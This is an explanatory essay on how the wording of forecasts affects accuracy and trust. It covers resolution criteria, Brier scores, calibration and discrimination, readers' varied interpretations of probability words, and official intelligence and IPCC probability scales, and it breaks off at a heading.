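# Words, Numbers and Detail in Forecasts: How Wording Affects Accuracy and Trust, and What This Means for Predictions about AI

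## What makes a forecast specific, and what makes it calibrated?

A forecast is a claim about the future. It combines an event, such as rain tomorrow or the fall of a government, with a degree of confidence that the event will happen. Weather forecasters often give that confidence as a number. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) point out in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that political forecasters mostly give it in words and tend to describe the event loosely too. Either habit makes a forecast harder to check afterwards. Wording may also affect how much readers trust the forecaster, which is separate from accuracy.

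### Vague events and vague chances

Lehner and colleagues take two examples from the 2006 forecast for Iran by Stratfor, a company that sells geopolitical analysis. Stratfor gave the cleric Mesbah Yazdi a "fair chance" of winning a seat in Iran's Assembly of Experts. The event is clear enough, since he either wins a seat or does not, but a "fair chance" might mean 20%, 50% or 80%. Stratfor also wrote that the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme would likely end with Tehran "eventually backing down". This event is unclear, because after a negotiated settlement each side could claim that the other had backed down, and "eventually" sets no date.

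Event specificity is how exactly a forecast states what will happen, to whom or what, by when and by what measure. Probability precision is how finely it states the chance, from a loose phrase to an exact percentage. A chance in words, such as "likely", is a verbal probability; a chance in figures is a numerical probability. A forecast can be exact in one respect and vague in the other, as in these invented forecasts about a city's new tram line:

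| | Vague chance | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|
| Vague event | "The tram may well be up and running before too long." | "There is a 70% chance that the tram will be up and running before too long." |
| Exact event | "The tram will probably carry paying passengers to all twelve stations by 30 June 2027, according to the transport authority." | "There is a 70% chance that the tram will carry paying passengers to all twelve stations by 30 June 2027, according to the transport authority." |

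Scoring a forecast requires the probability that the forecaster stated and the outcome, written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Only a forecast with an exact event and an exact probability provides both. A forecast that says "probably" and sets a firm deadline can be matched to an outcome, but it states no numerical probability, and people disagree widely about what such words mean. Researchers can ask readers to supply a number (an imputed probability), but the score then depends on the readers' interpretation as well as the forecaster's judgment. A forecast of "a 70% chance" that a tram will open "before too long" states a probability but does not define the event clearly. If half the line opens in August 2027, nobody can say whether the outcome is 1 or 0, so the 70% looks rigorous but cannot be checked.

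Vagueness also makes it hard for forecasters to learn. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember "fair chance" as having meant a low probability if the event didn't happen, and a high one if it did. Vague forecasts are also harder to use. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) point out in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that a policymaker cannot multiply "a fair chance" by the damage from a war to calculate the expected loss.

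Some forecasters told Lehner and colleagues that naming exact events would stop them from saying what they meant, and that exact percentages suggest a precision they do not have. The first objection has some merit, because "backing down" conveys that a government will accept less than it publicly demanded, and no single measurable outcome captures that. The second is weaker, because a forecaster can say "about 70%" without claiming to know that the probability is 70% rather than 69%.

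### Resolution criteria

In a forecasting tournament, many people forecast the same events and the organisers compare their accuracy. The events must be exact, so the organisers write resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether an event happened. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose an election or confidence vote, or otherwise leave office as Italy's leader before 1 January 2012.

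*‘Operationalizable’ questions* recommends a quick check for such questions, the political scientist Philip Tetlock's "Clairvoyance Test". A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could give it a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" does not clearly pass. Neither does the question of whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply, because it is unclear how to define such a goal or tell one from another. The suggested remedy is to ask several exact questions around the theme, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050. This partly addresses the forecasters' complaint about clarity, though the questions may still miss part of what "decline" means.

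Staff at Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compare resolution criteria to a legal contract. Even carefully drafted questions can turn out to be impossible to score. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question is defective, and it scores neither kind. One question was whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026, but the question's author did not know that Facebook had already done so. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the platform's historical annulment rate at about 8%. They had a human expert check 100 of their own machine-written questions, and three needed annulling, all because data were unavailable. In one case, a US government shutdown had halted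 data collection.

A question can also resolve unambiguously and still give the wrong answer to what people wanted to know. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved as "no". Rethink Priorities, the research organisation behind the guide, therefore advises question writers to think through edge cases and name a fall-back in case the chosen source fails.

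### Numbers that are not probabilities

A forecast can contain a number without stating a probability. "Sales will double next year" is a point prediction, which gives a single value or date with no probability attached. The percentage in "Unemployment will fall to 4%" describes the labour market, not the forecaster's confidence. In meteorology, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists the amount of rain and the probability of rain as different kinds of forecast, with different methods for checking them.

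We can measure how far a point prediction missed. If someone predicts that sales will double and they rise by 80%, the prediction was 20 percentage points too high. But we can't tell from the prediction whether the forecaster thought a doubling was almost certain or just the most likely of many results. The forecaster surely didn't mean that sales had a 100% chance of exactly doubling, since nearly every point prediction would be wrong if read that way. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that forecasts should be probability distributions, but accepts that decision-making, reporting requirements and tradition often call for single values. For quantities and dates, Metaculus asks its users for a distribution showing how much probability they put on each part of the range.

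### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the events she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and the events she gives 20% happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A single measure that depends on both comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared errors:

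Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is each stated probability and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier's original formula also added the error on the event not happening, which doubles every score for a yes-or-no question. Mellers and colleagues use that version, so they give 0.02 for a 90% forecast that comes true and 1.62 for one that does not, where the formula above gives 0.01 and 0.81.

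Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Bruno, forecast the same ten events, and three happen. The base rate, or overall frequency, is 30%.

| Event | Outcome | Anna | Anna's squared error | Bruno | Bruno's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 40% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 20% | 0.64 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0 | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0 | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
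| 6 | 0 | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Total | 3 | | 2.00 | | 0.90 |
| Brier score | | | 0.20 | | 0.09 |

Anna's calibration is perfect. She gave 40% to five events, of which two happened, and 20% to five events, of which one happened. Bruno is less well calibrated, since only three of the four events he gave 90% happened, and none of the six he gave 10%. Yet his score of 0.09 is less than half of Anna's 0.20, and lower is better. He did better even though one bad miss, event 4, accounts for 0.81 of his total error of 0.90. A forecaster who knew only the base rate and said 30% every time would score 0.21, so whatever Anna knew about the individual events improved her score by only 0.01.

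A standard decomposition shows where the difference comes from:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error and discrimination are calculated from forecasts grouped by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened, weighted by group size. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, weighted the same way. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

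- Anna's calibration error is 0 and her discrimination is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01. Her score is 0 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.20.
- Bruno's calibration error is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.75)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.015. His discrimination is 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.135. His score is 0.015 − 0.135 + 0.21 = 0.09.

Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, calls the discrimination term "resolution" (unrelated to resolution criteria), and Bosse and colleagues call it "refinement". Because of the uncertainty term, Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. If only 1% of events happen, a forecaster who says 1% every time scores about 0.01 without distinguishing the events that happen from those that don't.

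Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed, and squaring the errors achieves this. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, her expected score, where lower is better, is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50%, and 0.30 if she says 100%. As Kolassa notes, using the size of the error without squaring it would not work, because it favours extreme answers. The same forecaster would expect an error of 0.42 if she said 70% and only 0.30 if she said 100%.

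### Why one outcome settles little

If an event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. There is also a philosophical difficulty, because on the subjectivist view described in *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 2013), a probability is a degree of belief and has no "correct" value in the world. An observer can still compare a set of forecasts with outcomes by counting how many of the events given a 70% chance happened.

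Judging calibration takes a fairly large set of forecasts. Bosse and colleagues observe that each question resolves only once, so it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. If a single event happens, that favours 70% over 60% by a ratio of only 7 to 6. If ten unrelated events each have a true chance of 60%, seven or more will still happen about 38% of the time, and a forecaster who said 70% for each will then look well calibrated or even too cautious. Over 100 questions, the expected number of events is 60 if the true chance is 60%, and 70 if it is 70%. Either count typically varies by about five, so the difference begins to show. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, the team that Mellers and her colleagues ran in the tournament, likewise writes in *The forecasting proficiency test* that it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell forecasters apart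 reliably. Moore and colleagues judged the project's calibration from 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions.

A single outcome is usually not enough to judge a forecast unless the forecast is extreme. One failure refutes a forecast of 100%, and when an event happens after someone gave it a 1% chance, it is reasonable to suspect that the forecaster misjudged it and wasn't just unlucky.

### Calibrated but uninformative

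*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a starker example of a problem suggested by Anna's record. In the example, it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated over an even number of days, but only the first helps someone decide when to carry an umbrella. Their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, respectively. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) traces the argument to statisticians writing around 1980.

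*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1998 result that a forecaster can become calibrated by using a randomised strategy, with no knowledge of the process that produces the events. Calibration alone therefore cannot identify an expert.

Poor calibration is also the easier fault to correct. Suppose a third forecaster says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. She separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, but her probabilities are badly calibrated. She scores 0.0625, much better than the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%. Anyone with her record could replace her 75% with 100% and her 25% with 0%. Foster and Hart prove that a version of this correction works as the forecasts come in. It replaces each probability she states with how often the event happened when she stated that probability before. In the long run, this removes the part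 of her score that is due to miscalibration. Relabelling can't help the forecaster who says 50% every day, because his forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

Calibration still matters to anyone who must act on a forecast as it stands. For example, a household deciding whether to insure against a flood needs a stated 20% to mean roughly 20%. Researchers therefore often report both calibration and discrimination. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports both for more than 1,500 intelligence forecasts. The two measures can rank forecasters differently. When Bosse and colleagues compared AI models on 1,499 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini had a slightly smaller calibration error than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018) but weaker discrimination (0.067 against 0.076). GPT-5 had the better Brier score, 0.149 against 0.155. Forecasting the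 base rate every time would have scored about 0.207.

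## How differently do people understand probability words?

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the text, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members the same question. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

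They had all approved the same sentence. No invasion came, so the estimate would have a Brier score of 0.04 on one member's reading and 0.64 on another's. Kent was most troubled that the drafters had misunderstood one another. This was their twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether they had spent five months agreeing only on words. He and a colleague drew up a chart that tied five phrases to odds, in which "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12 percentage points. The CIA did not adopt it, but intelligence agencies introduced similar official scales in the 2000s.

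In a better-known case, before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to evaluate a CIA plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. According to a 1979 history cited in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

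The memorandum was also vague about the event it was forecasting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success" and added that it could contribute to Castro's eventual overthrow even if it did not achieve everything at once. They took a favourable view of the chance of initial military success, but said that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. A hurried reader could easily have thought the favourable view applied to the whole plan.

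A number might not have prevented the invasion, because Kennedy went ahead despite plenty of other reasons for doubt. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Bay of Pigs Invasion*, several advisers opposed the plan outright, Castro's government knew that an attack was coming, and the expected uprising never happened. The memorandum assessed a landing near the town of Trinidad, but Kennedy later told the CIA to find a more remote site. Gray still blamed himself for the wording in 1977, but he was judging it with hindsight.

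### Asking people for a number

The simplest way to find out what a probability word means to people is to ask them for a percentage. David Wark did this in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion article to Kent's essay. He sent a questionnaire to US intelligence offices and policy staffs, and 240 analysts and 63 policy officers replied. For each of 41 expressions, they chose a percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, or marked the question as not applicable. Wark counted an expression as having a consensus if at least 70% of respondents answered within 10 percentage points of the most common answer.

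| Expression | Analysts' most frequent answer | Analysts within 10 points of it | Policy officers' most frequent answer | Policy officers within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% | not asked | not asked |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Could | 50% | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
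| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

People therefore understand some probability words much more consistently than others. "Almost certainly" means much the same thing to nearly everyone. "Serious possibility", the phrase in the Yugoslav estimate, was among the least consistently understood that Wark tested. The analysts' answers had two peaks, and what he calls the significant range ran from 25% to 95%. For "probably" it ran from 50% to 90%, which is still wide enough to matter to someone deciding whether to prepare for a war.

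The 50% for "possibly" may partly reflect people who meant "I can't tell" rather than "the chances are even". When people marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so an answer of 10% to 90% counted as 50%. The survey may also overstate agreement, because Wark ran it informally, colleagues could compare answers, and people who disliked putting numbers on words probably didn't reply.

Mosteller and Youtz (1990) later combined 20 such surveys in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, comparing the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions the averages varied only modestly between studies, so Mosteller and Youtz suggested that the words might be suitable for standard definitions. The exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different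 people. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, by Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, likewise found that physicians, medical students and other medical professionals gave almost the same median values for 12 expressions.

Averages conceal disagreement between individuals, so these results can make the problem look smaller than it is. If half of a group reads "likely" as 60% and half reads it as 80%, the average is 70%, the same as in a group where everyone reads it as 70%. A forecaster who writes for one minister needs to know how that minister reads the word. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) reviews recent research and finds that individuals, including professionals, still differ widely, even over "certain" and "impossible". *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a systematic review, is more encouraging,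 as it identified five terms that lay people and health professionals interpreted reliably. It seems that a small vocabulary works tolerably well and should exclude "possible" and similar words.

People also generally place negative probability words further from 50% than the corresponding positive ones. In Wark's survey, "likely" most often meant 70%, while "unlikely" most often meant 20%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found the same general pattern in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*. So "the government is likely to survive" and "the government is unlikely to fall" may convey different probabilities of survival, about 70% and 80% on Wark's figures.

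### What one word means to one person

A single percentage doesn't tell us how loosely someone uses a word. A person who says that "likely" means 70% might accept it for anything from 50% to 90%, or only for 65% to 75%. The psychologists Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu treat a probability word as a fuzzy set, a category that numbers can belong to partly. A membership function records how well each number fits the word. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, describes how researchers obtain one. For "likely", the steps are:

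1. The researcher lists the probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.
2. For each one, the participant rates how well the number could substitute for "likely", on a 21-point scale from "not at all" to "absolutely".
3. The researcher plots the ratings against the probabilities and reads off the lowest and highest numbers that fit at all, the number that fits best (the peak), and the distance from lowest to highest (the spread).

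Here are invented ratings from one participant, with the scale numbered from 0 to 20:

| Probability | 0–40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with "likely" | 0 | 4 | 14 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 0 |

Her peak is 70% and her spread is 40 points, from 50% to 90%. She thinks "likely" suits 80% almost as well as 70%, but suits 50% poorly. The ratings are not probabilities, so they don't have to add up to a fixed total. For example, she could have given 20 to both 70% and 80%.

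The method separates how loosely each person uses a word from how much people disagree about its best-fitting number, which a simple survey mixes together. Dhami and Mandel report that "possible" spans 63 percentage points for some physicians. For the legal phrase "reasonable doubt", individual spreads average around 40 points, while the standard deviation of people's best-fitting numbers is at most 11 points. Even if everyone agreed on the best-fitting number for a phrase like this, each person would still apply it to a wide range of probabilities.

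Dhami describes a study that worked in the other direction, from numbers to words. In it, 119 CIA analysts listed the phrases they used for probability and ranked them from lowest to highest. They then saw 101 red and black spinners, one for each whole percentage of red from 0% to 100%, and used their phrases to describe the chance of a pointer landing on red. The analysts used about eight phrases each, but 170 between them. Each analyst was fairly consistent, so much of the confusion came from differences between people.

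### What shifts the reading of a word

People also read the same word differently depending on the event. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people express doubt, as a guide for designers of language models. It cites experiments in which people took an expression to mean a higher probability when the event was common than when it was rare. For instance, "Rain is likely tomorrow" may suggest 85% in Bergen and 60% in Cairo. Readers are sensible to use what they know about the climate, but the forecaster has probably used it already, in which case readers who adjust for it again count the base rate twice.

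The severity of an outcome also affects how people interpret probability words. Ulmer and colleagues report that people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. This may be because people soften bad news out of politeness, so a patient told that deafness is "possible" might suspect that the doctor thinks it is probable.

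Dhami and Mandel report the opposite effect, in which listeners can judge a severe outcome to be less probable than a mild one when speakers choose words to spare someone's feelings. In one study, people described a 50% chance that a friend's shares would lose value. Those who wanted to be kind were more likely to call it "a small probability", whereas those who only wanted to inform were more likely to say "evenly probable". This is compatible with the comparison of deafness and insomnia, where the word stays the same and only the condition changes. In a conversation, the speaker also picks a weaker word for worse news, and the listener may not fully correct for this.

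People can also interpret probability words differently depending on whether a forecast is about success or failure. In a study of intelligence analysis that Dhami and Mandel cite, people gave higher numbers to words for low probabilities and lower numbers to words for high probabilities when the words described the chance of failure rather than success, so they distinguished less sharply between the words when they were about failure.

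The size of such effects in real reports is hard to judge. Wark put some of his expressions into sentences from intelligence documents, with the names changed, and compared the answers with those for the expressions alone. The most frequent answers agreed to within 10 points. But he used only one sentence for each comparison and did not deliberately vary how common or serious the events were, so this is weak evidence against context effects.

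People who use "likely" differently usually don't know that they do. If they knew, they could ask each other for a number. Dhami and Mandel report that people's judgments of whether they have communicated successfully are unrelated to whether they have. Normal conversation rarely reveals the mistake, since two people can agree that a war is "unlikely" while having different odds in mind. Kent found out only because someone happened to ask. Dhami mentions a proposed remedy, a tool that would convert the lowest-ranked phrase in one person's vocabulary into the lowest-ranked phrase in another's, and so on up the list. This could work, given that individual CIA analysts are consistent in how they use these phrases, but the tool would need everyone's vocabulary in advance.

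### The same chance, opposite conclusions

Suppose a doctor thinks an operation has a 20% chance of curing a patient. She could say "there is a small chance that it will work" or "it is doubtful that it will work". Both reasonably describe 20%. But if she went on to say "because", she would naturally give a reason the operation might succeed after the first phrase, such as the patient's age, and a reason it might fail after the second.

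Researchers call this property directionality, and the psychologists Teigen and Brun are known for studying it. Positive expressions such as "a small chance" draw attention to the event happening, and negative ones such as "doubtful" or "unlikely" to it not happening. Kent wrote in a footnote that if an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance of something important, calling it "improbable" will probably convey a much more negative attitude than the analyst intends.

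Directionality can influence decisions more than the probability itself does. Dhami and Mandel cite a study in which people were more willing to recommend a medical treatment when a positive expression described its chance of working, even though they read that expression as a lower probability than the negative alternative. In another study, people took more precautions against a climate-related hazard when the warning used positive expressions, including more that turned out to be unnecessary. Translating "doubtful" into 20% therefore loses the word's negative direction, which affects what readers do. Any attempt to score verbal forecasts has the same problem, because the imputed probability may be right and still leave out the author's main message.

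Numbers are not entirely neutral either. Dhami and Mandel note that people tend to see them as positive, so "a 20% chance that it will work" is closer in effect to "a small chance" than to "doubtful". A forecaster can reduce the imbalance by stating both the 20% chance that the operation will work and the 80% chance that it won't.

### "Can", "could" and the top of the range

Probability words can also distort forecasts of quantities. Suppose a magazine tests 100 laptop batteries. Ten last five hours, twenty last six, forty last seven, twenty last eight and ten last nine. Suppose people then have to complete the sentence "It is unlikely that a battery will last … hours". Five and nine hours are equally good answers, because each has a 10% chance. In experiments like this, people tend to choose the high end, or even a value above any in the data, such as ten hours. They do the same with "possible",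 although every value from five to nine hours is possible and seven is the most common. Dhami and Mandel call this the extremity effect.

The effect makes speakers and readers understand the same word differently. A speaker uses "unlikely" for a value that never occurred in the test, while Wark's respondents most often took it to mean 20%. According to Dhami and Mandel, using only an exact number weakens the effect. Adding a number to the word does not remove the effect, which is larger when the word comes before the number.

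"Can" and "could" can be used in the same way. An advertisement that says a battery "can last nine hours" gives the longest time, not the typical one, and the claim is true if a single battery lasted that long. Kent lists "could" as a synonym for "possible", and adds that analysts also used it for a mere capability, as when they wrote that the Soviets "could develop" a certain radar without evidence that they were doing so. Yet respondents in Wark's survey most often read "could" as 50%. A forecaster who writes that losses "could reach" $10 billion may therefore mean the worst case they can imagine, while some readers take it as an even chance. The forecaster can avoid this by also giving a typical value or the probability that losses will reach that level.

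### The case for words

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that his effort to assign fixed odds to probability words gave language a bogus precision. They defended phrases such as "may well", which suggest odds without stating them. They also pointed out that many readers are poets too and will miss a carefully chosen meaning however hard the writer works. Kent accepted this last point but thought "may well" let writers say something without committing to it.

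One of several stronger arguments for words is that they convey how rough a judgment is. Dhami reports that analysts in Canada worried about false precision, as did the forecasters who spoke to Lehner and colleagues, and found it hard to calculate a number when the uncertainty came from missing knowledge. They also feared that managers would use numbers to evaluate them, which is a reason for analysts, but not their readers, to prefer words. Saying "about 70%" partly addresses the worry about precision, and Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners usually take round numbers as approximate even without the "about". Listeners don't normally take "50%" to rule out 47%, whereas "52%" does suggest a careful calculation.

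Another argument for using words is that they can carry advice. According to Dhami and Mandel, people see verbal probabilities as giving clearer implicit recommendations than numbers do. Residents are more likely to hear advice to prepare in "there is a real chance of flooding" than in "25%". This saves time if the reader trusts the speaker and wants the same things. Otherwise, the reader cannot easily separate the speaker's preferences from the evidence. People who wrote reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have admitted to choosing probability terms to suit policymakers' demand for information they can act on. A forecaster could instead state the probability and then give the advice openly.

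The difficulty grows when readers have to combine forecasts. Dhami and Mandel report that people average and multiply probabilities less accurately when the probabilities are in words. If two advisers each say "70%", people tend to average the forecasts to 70%, but if both say "likely", people tend to add the opinions together and conclude that the event is very likely. That conclusion can be correct if the advisers have independent evidence, but the words alone don't justify it. Using several qualifiers in one sentence causes similar trouble. Kent calculated that if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" should mean about 56%, which hardly any writer intends.

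The most serious argument is that speakers sometimes have no number to give. Kent agreed, despite his sympathy for numbers. He wanted to reserve "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. He therefore insisted that writers never modify the word, as the Yugoslav estimate had done with "serious". The idea is attractive, but it depends on readers knowing the rule, and in the studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people's readings of "possible" average 42% and range from 17% to 89%.

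A numerical range can express the same ignorance more openly. A forecaster who says "somewhere between 20% and 60%" makes clear that they doubt an invasion is nearly certain or nearly impossible, but can't say much more. Dhami and Mandel think a range may be the best option when an exact figure would misrepresent what the forecaster knows. But ranges cause misunderstandings too. Some readers treat the upper bound as the correct value, and some base their decision on the lower bound alone. In one study, nearly half of participants put off a decision to wait for more information, even though waiting carried a penalty.

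## Do official scales that tie words to numbers solve the problem?

Like Kent's chart, an official probability scale ties each approved word to a numerical range. Analysts can keep writing "likely", and readers can look up what it means. This works only if readers consult the same scale the author used.

### The same words on four scales

The US scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The UK scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for government analysts. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces the scale from NATO's 2016 intelligence doctrine.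 *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) lists terms that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses.

| | US | UK | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very (or highly) unlikely | 5–20% | about 10–20% | under 10% | under 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | about 25–35% | 10–40% | under 33% |
| Middle term | "Roughly even chance": 45–55% | "Realistic possibility": about 40% to just under 50% | "Even chance": 40–60% | "More likely than not": over 50% |
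| Likely | 55–80% | about 55–75% | 60–90% | over 66% |
| Very (or highly) likely | 80–95% | about 80–90% | over 90% | over 90% |

NATO's scale has only these five terms. The other scales add terms for the extremes, such as "almost no chance" (1–5%) in the US, "remote chance" (up to about 5%) in the UK and "exceptionally unlikely" (under 1%) at the IPCC.

On all four scales, a 70% chance is "likely" and a 30% chance is "unlikely". But a 58% chance is "likely" on the US scale and "an even chance" on the NATO scale. "Unlikely" could mean a 12% chance in a NATO report and a 42% chance in a US report.

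The official meaning of a word can also change within one country. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) reproduces an earlier scale from the UK's Defence Intelligence, on which "unlikely" meant 15–20%. The current UK range is about 25–35%, so anyone comparing old and new British reports needs to know which scale each author used.

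The UK scale also has gaps between its bands, so none of its terms covers 22%, 38% or 52%. Strictly, it has no term for an exactly even chance, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%. PHIA marks the bounds as approximate, so an analyst could use a term for a number slightly outside its band, but the reader would not know.

The US bands have no gaps between them, but they stop at 1% and 99%, so a 1-in-1,000 risk has no proper term. The IPCC's ranges overlap, since anything "very likely" is also "likely". Wintle and colleagues point out that readers could take "likely" to mean 67–90% or 67–100%, and they think the wider range, which the IPCC intends, is not intuitive. In ordinary speech, someone who calls an event "likely" usually implies it is not almost certain.

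A scale also doesn't make a vaguely described event any clearer. ODNI deals with that problem in a separate standard, where it tells analysts to address the timing and nature of an outcome as well as its likelihood.

### Do readers use the scales?

David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's scale on sentences from its own reports, such as a statement that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the IPCC meant. Some saw only the sentence, some could also open the IPCC's table, and some saw the official range in brackets after the word. According to Wintle and colleagues, the best estimate fell within that range 21% of the time with words only, 19% with the table and 30% with brackets. On average, participants took "likely" to mean 54% and "unlikely" to mean 44%. In another of Budescu's studies, participants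 opened the table only one time in eight. Brackets also helped in a replication across 24 countries and 17 languages.

The way the IPCC writes its ranges may cause some of the trouble. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave answers further from 50% when they saw "66–100%" instead of "over 66%".

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the US scale, whose bands don't overlap. Their 924 participants, about half of them Australian, were members of the public who had asked to hear more about a research project. Each read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, two for each of "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats and again asked for a lowest, highest and best estimate.

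The main measure was how far a participant's range overlapped with the official one:

Overlap = width of the part that both ranges cover ÷ width from the lowest to the highest number in either range

Suppose a participant thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%, while the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 points, from 5% to 15%, and together cover 19 points, from 1% to 20%. The overlap is therefore 10/19, or 53%.

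| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the full scale | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the cursor is on the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Showing the numbers in brackets helped far more than the other formats, mainly because participants didn't have to do anything to see them. Only 47% of participants given a link ever clicked on it, and they did so for about two of the eight sentences. Even among them, the overlap was still only 44%.

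These figures understate how well people understood the scale. Someone who takes "even chance" to mean 45–55% does not contradict NATO's range of 40–60%, yet the formula gives an overlap of only 50%. Mandel and Irwin therefore prefer to measure how much of the participant's range lies inside the official one, which in this case is 100%. When they reanalysed Wintle's data this way, agreement rose in every format, but brackets still produced higher agreement.

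### Words, numbers or both

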